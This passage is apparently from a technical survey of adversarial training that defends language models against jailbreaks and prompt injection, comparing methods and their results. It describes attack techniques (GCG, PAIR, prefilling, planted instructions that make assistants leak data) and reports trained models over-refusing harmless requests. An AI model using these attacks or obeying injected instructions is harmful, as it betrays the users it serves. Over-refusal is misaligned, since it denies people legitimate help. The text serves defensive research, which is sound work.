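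$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x',y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

where *θ₀* stands for the teacher's weights. To save memory, the method compares only the teacher's 100 most likely tokens individually and treats all the others as one group.

Suppose the student has written "Sure, 7 across is" and gives a probability of 0.9 to "LANTERN" and 0.1 to "one", which would start a refusal. The teacher, which has seen only the plain request, gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 1.76, and reducing it makes the student more likely to refuse. The toward-and-away loss would directly train the student at this prefix only if the prefix appeared in a training answer.

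Proposition 3 explains why matching the teacher should help the student recover. Let *K(w)* be the divergence between everything the student might write after prefix *w* and everything the teacher might write. It equals the sum of the divergences at each later token, averaged over the student's possible continuations. Then

$$\big|\,r_\theta(x',w)-r_{\theta_0}(x,w)\,\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

The proof sorts all continuations into those that refuse and those that don't. This sorting can't increase the divergence, and a small divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities means the probabilities are close. If *K(w)* is 0.02, the student's recovery probability is within 10 percentage points of the teacher's, so if the teacher recovers 95% of the time, the student recovers at least 85% of the time. Unlike the other two propositions, this one doesn't require the probabilities at different prefixes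 to be independent.

The guarantee is weak if the teacher itself rarely recovers, and it rules out nothing once *K(w)* reaches 2. The training loss averages the divergence over the tokens, whereas *K(w)* sums it, so an average of only 0.01 per token over 200 tokens brings *K(w)* to 2. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and other gaps between the theory and the method, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

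### How well it worked

Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B for five rounds and Llama-3-8B for seven. For Llama, they also told the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests not used in training.

They measured the best-of-all attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded. The attacks included GCG, PAIR and sampling 1,000 answers to the unmodified request. The table also shows how often the models complied with harmless requests from XSTest and how accurately they answered MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which test general knowledge.

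| Model | Best-of-all attack success | Compliance with harmless XSTest requests | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen, DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen, Adversarial Self-Distillation | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen, DAT followed by two rounds of Adversarial Self-Distillation | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama, DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
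| Llama, Adversarial Self-Distillation | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

The new method was much more robust than DAT on both models. Most of the difference came from PAIR, which succeeded against DAT on 35% of requests for Qwen and 38% for Llama, compared with 3% and 0% for the new method. Hu and colleagues had measured far lower PAIR success against DAT, so the size of the advantage depends on how the attack is run.

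The Llama result is also somewhat optimistic, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues reported the round with the lowest best-of-all rate on the test requests. The rate rose again to 14% and 16% in later rounds. They trained each model only once, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

The training attacks became less useful as the models improved. For Qwen, the number of successful prompts kept for training fell from 5,784 in the first round to 11 in the fifth. The models received no corrective training for failures that all the attacks missed.

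### One refusal or many

The toward term trains the model to output one particular sentence, and DAT seems to have taught Qwen little else. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of the 100 harmful requests. After DAT, a single refusal made up 99.66% of the 100,000 answers, and only 268 answers were distinct, compared with 99,981 after Adversarial Self-Distillation.

One test of whether DAT had made refusing more likely in general compared the probabilities of fixed texts before and after training. DAT raised the average log-probability per token of its own standard refusal by 4.0, but lowered that of other good refusals by 45.5 and that of harmful answers by 105.8. Adversarial Self-Distillation made every group of refusals more likely and harmful answers slightly less likely.

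The difference also showed up after prefilling. Akhondzadeh and colleagues took 59 harmful answers from the original Qwen model and made the trained models continue from their first few tokens. By eight prefilled tokens, DAT no longer refused directly. It complied in only a minority of cases, but it often stopped abruptly or kept repeating the same word. The new model still refused directly in a substantial share of cases, and in others it avoided giving harmful help without explicitly refusing. For example, after an opening that promised a script for tracking people, it added, "Just kidding, that's illegal".

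DAT's broken answers are not harmful, so training protected the model against more than the exact answers it was trained on. This supports the point about shared weights. But training didn't teach the model how to finish the answer sensibly.

Adversarial Self-Distillation had no such advantage on Llama. After eight prefilled tokens, both models complied 9% of the time, and the DAT model explicitly refused more often (16% compared with 6%). Better recovery therefore can't fully explain why Adversarial Self-Distillation resisted attacks better on Llama.

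### The cost in harmless requests

Over-refusal is the main weakness of these results. XSTest contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The original Qwen model complied with 210 of them, but after Adversarial Self-Distillation it complied with only 78.

Refusals increased sharply even where a dangerous reading of the prompt was plainly wrong. The refusal rate rose from 4% to 64% for figurative language and from 0% to 92% for requests for definitions. Nearly all of these refusals were indirect. In one case, the model called stopping a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing it. MMLU accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice tests would have missed the problem.

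Without the benign anchor, the model can stop answering harmless requests. In a separate experiment, Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama for one round with and without the anchor. Without it, the best-of-all attack success rate was 1%, but the model complied with none of the XSTest requests. With it, the model complied with 75.6% of them, but attacks still succeeded on 98% of harmful requests. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the model also answers harmless requests.

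In the main Llama run, half of the anchor prompts were harmless requests that looked harmful. That model complied with 44.0% of XSTest requests, which suggests that such examples aren't enough by themselves. Other settings also differed between the Qwen and Llama runs, so the results don't show how much these examples helped.

### Rewards from a judge

Developers can also let the model write its own answer and have a judge score it, instead of training the model toward a fixed refusal. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training in which an attacking model steers conversations to get forbidden help from a defending model. A judge uses written criteria to score how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible one. The attacker is trained to raise the score and the defender to lower it, either by refusing or by giving a safe answer.

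A harm score doesn't require particular wording, so if someone asks the crossword assistant for a solution, "I can't tell you that" and "Think of something that gives light" could both get the best score. To make the model favour the useful hint over the refusal, developers also need a separate reward for helpfulness or other training on ordinary requests. The defender may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

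A reward also gives less detailed guidance than a teacher, because the judge provides one score for a finished answer, while the teacher in Adversarial Self-Distillation provides probabilities at every token. Qi and colleagues point out that a model can learn from a reward to recover from bad openings only if it writes them during training. A strong attacker helps by making those openings more common.

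### Consistency with the clean answer

A model's own answer to the plain request can also replace the fixed refusal. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first had a model answer each harmful request without a jailbreak. They then trained it to give the same answer when a jailbreak surrounded the request. If *x* is the plain request and *y* the model's original answer to it, the loss is

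$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')$$

This is the toward term again, except that the refusal now comes from the model and fits the request. If developers change their rules about what the model should refuse, they can generate new answers instead of rewriting the training data. Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal activity on the two prompts, which doesn't require an answer at all. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, including a version trained on answers from an older Gemini model:

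| Training | Jailbreak success on ClearHarm | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Own clean answers | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching internal activity | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Clean answers from an older model | 11.2% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training on the model's own answers gave strong protection, but the model refused more harmless requests. The version trained on an older model's answers refused fewer, so fresh answers aren't clearly better. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce over-refusal, but they didn't test this. They used only 86 XSTest requests and a different judge, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Akhondzadeh and colleagues.

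Irpan and colleagues used a prepared set of jailbreaks and didn't search for new ones during training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested a similar loss with new attacks in each round. They used Llama's answers to the plain requests as targets and included ordinary requests as an anchor. After three rounds, the best-of-all attack success rate was 2%, but the model complied with only 3.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, so letting it supply its own refusals didn't prevent over-refusal.

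Consistency training also trains on a single answer from its first token, so Proposition 1 applies to it. The loss doesn't determine what the model does after a compliant opening. Irpan and colleagues suggest combining their method with that of Qi and colleagues by training the model to switch from a harmful answer to its clean one at a random point. Adversarial Self-Distillation has a similar aim. It compares the student with the clean teacher at every token of the student's own answer.

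All of these methods assume that the model behaves well when nobody is attacking it. If it answers a plain harmful request, consistency training teaches it to answer that request under a jailbreak too. Irpan and colleagues removed such requests from their training data. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence from Africa and Mani that consistency training can make existing misbehaviour worse.

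## Choosing which wrong answers to train against

A classifier with a thousand labels has 999 wrong answers for each input, and its training can cover all of them. A text-producing model can train against only a small sample of its wrong answers, so what it learns to resist depends on which ones developers choose.

Prompt injection is a convenient case for studying this choice because developers can check how close each wrong answer is to the answer the model gives without the injection.

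### StruQ and Meta-SecAlign

*StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, which put the user's instruction and outside data in separate fields, divided by reserved markers. Software in front of the model stops outsiders from using those markers. Developers then plant instructions in the data field and train the model to still answer the user's instruction. The loss is again the toward term, which doesn't include any particular wrong answer.

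SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign also make a chosen wrong answer less likely. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) builds each training example from two entries in a general instruction dataset. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data field contains "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The right answer *y_c* is the recipe the model writes without the yoga question in the data field. The wrong answer *y_w* is what it writes when asked only the yoga question.

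Training uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, which compares the model with a frozen reference copy from before training. For an attacked prompt *x*, the change in preference is

$$g=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}$$

and the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta g}}$$

where *β* sets how quickly the loss falls as the preference changes. If training makes the recipe ten times as likely and the yoga answer a thousand times less likely, *g* is 9.2. With *β* = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34.

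On AgentDojo, which tests assistants that use tools such as email, this training reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 14.7% to 1.9%. The original SecAlign put the planted instructions at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's own. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the model completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%.

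In Meta-SecAlign, the wrong answers are the model's own answers to instructions drawn at random, although *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes the wrong answers in this kind of training as hand-crafted. A random instruction rarely has much to do with the user's task, so the wrong answer is usually easy to tell from the right one.

### Near and far wrong answers

Suppose a user asks a model a true-or-false question about a weather forecast, and the right answer is "True". An attacker plants an instruction to multiply a number, which gives "98". The model can learn to reject "98" without considering the forecast, because a number can't answer a true-or-false question. This teaches it little about resisting an instruction that leads to "False".

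Gong and colleagues argue that real attackers often want wrong answers that are close to the correct one. For example, a seller might hide an instruction in a product description so that a shopping assistant recommends Product 3 instead of Product 1. Both answers have the form the user expects.

For a classifier, the corresponding idea is the margin, the lead of the correct label *y* over its closest rival. If *s_j* is the score of label *j*, then

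$$\text{margin}=s_y-\max_{j\neq y}s_j$$

The maximum covers the whole list of labels, so it always finds the closest rival. A text model would need the most likely answer other than the right one:

$$y^\star=\arg\max_{y\neq y_c}\ \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Gong and colleagues start from this objective, but no search can go through every possible answer, so they look for an answer close to the right one, assuming that close answers tend to be likely.

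Their evidence for this assumption is weak. For 6,133 examples, they joined the user's prompt separately to the right answer and to the attacker's answer, then measured the distance between the embeddings of the two texts. Closer answers were more likely under Meta-SecAlign, but the correlation was only −0.22, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers' log-probabilities.

### How LocalAlign works

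LocalAlign has three steps:

1. **Warm-up.** Train the model with an existing method such as Meta-SecAlign, so that it already tends to follow the user's instruction.
2. **Generate a near but wrong answer.** Have a model write a new instruction of the same general kind as the user's. The new instruction must work on the same data and require a meaningfully different answer. For the forecast, it might ask whether rain is likely. The answer to the new instruction, "False", becomes the wrong answer, and the instruction goes into the data field.
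3. **Train with weights.** Apply the DPO loss, with a larger *β* for nearer wrong answers.

The generator writes the new instruction in a single inference step, without repeated search. It doesn't calculate any distance either, because its rules are supposed to keep the answer close. The wrong answer must also come from a planted instruction. If the forecast changed, "False" might become the right answer, and the model should be free to give it.

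The third step measures nearness by the model's own probabilities. For example *i*, the margin is

$$m_i=\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x_i)-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x_i)$$

and the weight compares it with the other margins in the same training batch:

$$\beta_i=\beta_0\exp\left(\lambda\tanh\frac{\mu-m_i}{s}\right)$$

Here *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the batch's margins. The function tanh ranges between −1 and 1, so unusual examples can't dominate. Gong and colleagues set *β₀* to 0.1 and *λ* to 1, which keeps *β_i* between 0.037 and 0.27. The final objective is the average DPO loss over the batch, with *β_i* in place of *β*.

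A batch of three examples shows the effect:

| How many times likelier the right answer is | Margin | *β_i* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 55 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 403 | 6 | 0.04 |

Before the model's preferences move away from the reference, the nearest answer influences the weights about five times as much as the farthest. A larger *β* also makes the loss level off sooner, so the extra influence comes mainly early in training.

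LocalAlign only approximates adversarial training. It generates the wrong answers once, after the warm-up, and doesn't search for new ones as the model improves.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Gong and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. On data similar to the training data, template attacks on Llama already succeeded only 1.44% of the time with Meta-SecAlign, so there was little left to improve. The gap between the two methods appeared on other tasks: HotpotQA (questions that require several passages), Qasper (questions about scientific papers) and InjecAgent (tests of assistants with tools).

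The table gives attack success rates for the strongest of several template attacks. The adaptive versions add fake field markers that resemble the real ones in embedding space.

| Model and test | Templates, Meta-SecAlign | Templates, LocalAlign | Adaptive, Meta-SecAlign | Adaptive, LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 44% | 8% | 55% | 23% |
| Llama, Qasper | 45% | 7% | 56% | 9% |
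| Llama, InjecAgent | 13.5% | 0% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 16% | 2% | 14% | 4% |
| Qwen, Qasper | 4% | 2% | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen, InjecAgent | 43.5% | 4.6% | 68.2% | 15.7% |

Stronger attackers still succeed fairly often. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections. These injections succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 65% against Meta-SecAlign and 25.5% against LocalAlign, averaged over HotpotQA and Qasper.

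LocalAlign also seemed to help against GCG, although its training didn't include GCG attacks. An adaptive version of GCG succeeded in 2.40% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 0.48% against LocalAlign, which would fit five successes and one success in a test set of 208 cases. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues measured a 20.7% success rate for adaptive GCG against their own Llama-3.1-8B model on the same benchmark, so the result depends heavily on how the attack is run.

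### What each step contributes

Gong and colleagues removed one step at a time and repeated the template attacks on Llama:

| Version | HotpotQA | Qasper | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign alone | 44% | 45% | 13.5% |
| LocalAlign without near answers | 24% | 27% | 21.5% |
| LocalAlign without warm-up | 17% | 14% | 0.7% |
| LocalAlign without weights | 20% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Full LocalAlign | 8% | 7% | 0% |

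Near answers made the largest difference. Without them, the improvement over Meta-SecAlign disappeared on InjecAgent and fell by about half on HotpotQA and Qasper. The remaining half must have come from the rest of the training.

The weights helped only when tanh limited them. Without tanh, attack success was 19% on HotpotQA and 27% on Qasper, no better overall than with equal weights. Dropping the generator's rule about the same kind of task also raised attack success on HotpotQA, to 27%, and dropping its rule about the same data raised it on Qasper, to 29%. All results on both datasets are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test cases each, so differences of a few points could be chance.

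Both models also lost some general ability. Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, and Qwen's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Most of the loss also occurred with Meta-SecAlign, which scored 75.2% and 50.2%. Gong and colleagues emphasise that LocalAlign scores at most about two points lower than Meta-SecAlign, but developers starting from an undefended model would see the full drop.

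### The cost of searching over inputs

The main argument for generating answers is that searching for the worst injection would take too much computation. Gong and colleagues estimate that training with GCG would take 31,928 GPU-hours, while ordinary training takes 2.5 hours on two chips, or 5 GPU-hours. The ratio is about 6,400, slightly less than four orders of magnitude, though they describe it as more than four.

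Other searches take much less compute. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on injections that other language models had rewritten in up to 240 attempts per example. This took 18 hours on 16 chips, or 288 GPU-hours, not counting the models that wrote and judged the injections. That is about 58 times as many GPU-hours as the ordinary training, although the chips were different.

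SecPO keeps randomly chosen wrong answers and searches for better inputs. It also changes the DPO loss. The usual reference model is undefended and reads the attacked prompt, so it tends to obey the injection. SecPO gives the reference model the clean prompt instead. An attack that evolved injections over 800 attempts succeeded on 89.1% of test cases against Meta-SecAlign. Input search lowered this to 29.2%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 12.3%.

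Chen, Peng and colleagues also tested 481 injections close in meaning to the user's task, using the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Attacks succeeded in 58.8% of cases without a defence and 55.1% with Meta-SecAlign. This supports the claim that training against random wrong answers leaves a model vulnerable to near ones. But SecPO reduced the rate to 12.3% without choosing near answers, so choosing them isn't the only way to reduce that vulnerability.

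One possible reason is that the search makes an unrelated instruction look like part of the user's task. In one training example, the user wants a program that finds prime numbers, and the injection presents an anagram of "fire" as a required final check. The wrong answer is still far from the right one, but the model has to work out that the extra step didn't come from the user.

*SecPO* shares its first author with *Meta-SecAlign*, so it isn't independent of that method, but it provides outside evidence about LocalAlign's premise. Its main experiments don't include LocalAlign, and the published results for SecPO and LocalAlign come from different tests, so they don't show which method works better.

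### Whether near answers are the dangerous ones

LocalAlign gives a wrong answer little weight if the model being protected assigns it a very low probability, even if a better injection would make that answer likely. The same problem arose with the two-pixel classifier, where "dog" was the closest rival on the original picture but the successful attack produced "horse". LocalAlign reduces the problem by measuring the margin with one injection already in place, but other injections may make other answers more likely.

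Length can also distort the measure. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a long wrong answer may appear far away just because it is long.

Nearness doesn't measure harm either. "Transfer $50" and "Transfer $500" differ by one character, but the second could empty someone's account. In a test case from Chen, Peng and colleagues, the user wanted a list of reviewers who liked a screen protector, and the injection told the assistant to email the user's address to a stranger. Sending that email is much worse than naming the wrong reviewer, but a loss weighted by nearness gives it less weight because it is further from the right answer.

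Some attacks succeed even though the model also gives the right answer. In a test of assistants that use tools, 140 attacks succeeded against SecPO, and in 75 of those cases the assistant also completed the user's task. Training that contrasts a right answer with a wrong one may not prepare a model for a response that contains both.

An attacker can also obtain a near answer without planting an instruction, by putting false information in the data. In *PIArena*, an independent platform for testing defences, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that many defences fail when the attacker's task matches the user's, because the attack can then be plain disinformation. On three of the platform's datasets with corrupted evidence, Gong and colleagues measured average attack success of 60.0% without a defence, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign. They designed LocalAlign to resist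 planted instructions, but a model that ignores those can still accept false information from a document.

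## Collecting and generating adversarial examples

To train a model against wrong answers, developers need inputs that lead to those answers. They can pay people to write these inputs, gather them from real users, find them with a search program or have another language model write them. The choice matters because models resist the kinds of attack they were trained on more reliably than other kinds.

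### People paid to break the model

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe an early large collection of adversarial conversations at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks. Each person talked with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn, the person saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave attackers two chances per turn to find a failure, and it produced training data because each choice labeled one reply as worse than the other.

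Ganguli and colleagues trained a model on these choices to score how harmless a reply is, then used the scores to make other assistants safer. Nearly half of the attacks targeted the model that supplied this training data.

The collection contains 38,961 attacks, including failed ones. Workers on Mechanical Turk received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or about $1.50 to $1.90 for each. At that rate the whole set would cost $58,000 to $74,000, not counting the researchers' time.

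People who write attacks by hand can adapt to the model's replies and notice failures that nobody listed in advance. In the dataset that Ganguli and colleagues collected, about 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so it mostly reflects what a few dozen people thought of. Ganguli and colleagues also let the workers decide what counted as harmful and didn't know what expertise the workers had. The dataset may therefore miss failures that only a chemist or a lawyer would recognise.

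### Attacks found in real use

Some users of public chatbots try to jailbreak them without being paid. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers extracted tactics from such jailbreaks, some by hand and others with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and used them to build a training set called WildJailbreak. A tactic such as wrapping a request in a story works for many requests, so developers can combine it with topics that the original user never raised.

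Attacks on released systems show what people really try, and the attackers' work costs the developer nothing. However, developers can collect these examples only after an attack has happened, and they miss successful methods that attackers keep to themselves. Jailbreaks written for an older model may also no longer work on its successor.

### Imitating human attackers

Human attacks are expensive, so developers want to replace or supplement them with automatic ones. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested which automatic attacks help models resist human attacks. They used text classifiers, whose mistakes are easy to count. In their main task, a classifier reads two short texts and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

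In an earlier project, people attacked a classifier that judged pairs of texts by writing second texts that fooled it. Researchers then trained stronger classifiers on these attacks and had people attack those too, for three rounds in all. Sinha and colleagues trained a classifier on the first round plus generated attacks, and tested it on all three rounds.

Some of the generated attacks came from TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two programs that replace individual words. Others came from CT-GAN, a text generator trained to fool a second network. The rest came from language models trained to imitate the 16,900 human attacks in the first round. One version of the imitator used a small classifier to steer the text toward the intended label. It tended to recombine phrases. For example, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from one attack about population growth in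 Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy on human attacks:

| Generated attacks added to training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitation with steering | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

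Imitating human attacks raised accuracy on the two later rounds by about 7 to 11 points. The other attacks lowered accuracy on the first two rounds and hardly changed it on the third. Imitating ordinary examples helped much less or not at all, so the gain came from the human attacks and not just from having a text generator. Even the best of these classifiers remained weak, since random guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time.

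How often an attack fooled the classifiers didn't predict whether training on its examples would help, so developers can't judge a set of examples by that rate alone. TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the classifiers at least 94% of the time, more often than the human or imitated attacks did. Wrong labels don't explain the results either. In samples of 100, 51% of TextFooler's labels were correct, compared with only 39% of the simpler imitator's, yet training on the imitations helped.

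The imitator needed about 1,000 human attacks to improve accuracy on both later rounds. With 500, accuracy on the second round was lower than without any generated attacks. In a second task, detecting hate speech, the gains from steered imitation on the later rounds were within the margin of error, and word replacement made little difference. The later rounds came from the earlier project, so nobody tried to break the retrained classifiers.

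### Token search inside training

People rarely write the unreadable suffixes that GCG finds, so imitating them won't produce such attacks. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, ran GCG during training instead. Finding one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes GCG about 20 minutes on an A100, a chip widely used for AI. Their method, R2D2, avoids starting over each time by keeping a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improving them as the model changes:

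1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each prompt with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the model's weights with the toward, away and utility terms.
4. Repeat 500 times, restarting a random fifth of the pool after every 50 updates to keep the attacks varied.

This makes 4,000 short searches. Full searches would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, whereas R2D2's whole training took 128 (16 hours on eight chips). Counting restarts, about 500 prompts pass through the pool, so each is attacked less thoroughly, with around 40 GCG steps on average instead of the 500 in a full attack. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 256 examples in each R2D2 update, which doesn't match the eight attacked prompts here, so their comparison may overstate how much compute R2D2 needs.

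R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack it trained on. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which rewrites requests. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several kinds of attack.

### Mixing token and embedding attacks

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combine paraphrases with the embedding search used in CAT. An embedding search that starts from a plain request stays close to that request's wording. MixAT first has a language model rephrase the request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches around the new wording. If *R(x)* is the set of paraphrases of *x*, and *δ* is a change to the embeddings no larger than *r*, the allowed inputs are

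$$A(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le r\,\}$$

About half of the training batches start from paraphrases and the rest from plain requests, because models trained on too few plain requests became worse at refusing them.

Dékány and colleagues compared several methods on the chatbot Zephyr-7B with 40 harmful requests. The best-of-all rate covers seven attacks, including human-written jailbreaks:

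| Training | Persuasive paraphrases | GCG | Best-of-all attack success | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85% | 100% | – |
| R2D2 | 65% | 0% | 77.5% | $192 |
| CAT, embeddings only | 25% | 12.5% | 67.5% | $20 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55% | 77.5% | $9 |
| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | $80 |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely but not paraphrases, and training on paraphrases alone left models vulnerable to GCG. Alternating between paraphrases and embedding attacks, without combining them in the same input, gave a best-of-all rate of 22.5%. MixAT's 15% is better, but only by three requests.

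GCG remained MixAT's main weakness, succeeding on 22.5% of requests against a Llama 3 model trained with MixAT. Adding a small share of GCG attacks to training reduced this to 2.5% but made training roughly eight times as expensive.

*MixAT* also provides direct evidence that the search has to continue as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the best-of-all rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The 12.5% differs from the 15% in the main results by one request.)

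Developers can also make better use of the examples they already have by giving the hardest ones more weight. When Zhang and colleagues did this with MixAT on Zephyr, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 1.25% to 0%. The four attacks didn't include persuasive paraphrases.

Over-refusal remained a problem. Compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest fell from 98.8% to 74% on Zephyr and from 98% to 40% on Llama 3.

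### Filling a grid of topics and styles

MixAT draws its persuasion strategies at random, so nothing ensures that every strategy gets a working attack on every topic. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, search for one attack of each kind. They use a grid with ten categories of risk, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination. The search works as follows:

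1. Pick a prompt from the grid at random, then pick a different cell, favouring cells whose prompts don't work well.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's topic, then its style.
3. Discard the new prompt if it is too similar to the original.
4. Give it to the model under attack, and have a judge compare the answer with the one obtained by the cell's current prompt.
5. Keep the prompt that led to the more harmful answer.

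A prompt that works for one topic is often a good starting point for another. Searches that generated every prompt from scratch, or only rewrote prompts within the same cell, were less successful.

After 2,000 rounds of this search, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against two less robust models. The similarity check in the third step is meant to keep the prompts different from one another, even though it lowers the success rate. Without it, 99% of the prompts against Llama 2 worked, but many cells contained nearly the same prompt.

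Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2, which gave 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 grids and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, with little change in the model's mathematics and general knowledge. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts worked.

Both tests used the same categories and search method. The 300 held-back prompts had been selected to break the old model, whereas the second search could target the new one. Testing only on held-back attacks therefore greatly underestimates what a persistent attacker could still find. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and training to help, but they tried only one.

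The grid also limits what the method can find. It has no cell for a topic or style that nobody listed, and each cell keeps only one prompt, even if it covers two separate weaknesses. The attacks are partly specific to the target model. On average, about half of the prompts worked on another model, but prompts developed against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time.

Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the method helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

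### Sampling prompts that fit a harmful answer

MixAT and Rainbow Teaming start from a harmful request or topic and look for other ways to ask. Hu and colleagues start from a harmful answer and look for prompts that could have led to it. They argue that adversarial training can fail because the inner search misses the worst input near a training prompt, or because the training prompts don't represent the many ways people ask for something. Better searches solve only the first problem. A model can resist an optimised suffix and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or another language.

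An ordinary language model writes from left to right, which makes it hard to start with an answer and generate a prompt that would lead to it. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order, so developers can supply the answer and have the model fill in the prompt. For the answer "The solution to 7 across is LANTERN", it might write "What is 7 across?" or "I gave up on 7 across yesterday. What was it?"

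In DAT, Hu and colleagues use such prompts as follows:

1. Take a harmful answer for each of 100 behaviours from HarmBench's training set.
2. Have the diffusion model LLaDA write 1,000 prompts for each answer.
3. Give these prompts to the model that needs protection, and have a judge score its answers.
4. Keep the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, 1,600 in all.
5. Train on them with CAT's embedding search, together with the penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour.

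The prompts stay the same throughout training, while the embedding search runs again as the model changes.

#### The bound and its assumptions

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let *q(x | y)* be the probability that, in real language, the prompt before a harmful answer *y* is *x*, and let *p(x | y)* be the diffusion model's version. *R_pop* is the average loss on prompts from *q*, after the worst allowed change to their embeddings, and *R_diff* is the same average for prompts from *p*. Training can lower *R_diff*, but developers care about *R_pop*. The theorem states that

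$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\;\le\;2M\varepsilon$$

under two assumptions. The loss must always lie between −*M* and *M*, and the diffusion model must be close enough to real language that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p(\cdot\mid y)\big)\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

TV stands for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that *q* and *p* give to any set of prompts. The proof uses the standard fact that if a quantity always lies between −*M* and *M*, its averages under *q* and *p* differ by at most 2*M* times the total variation. Averaging over the harmful answers gives the theorem.

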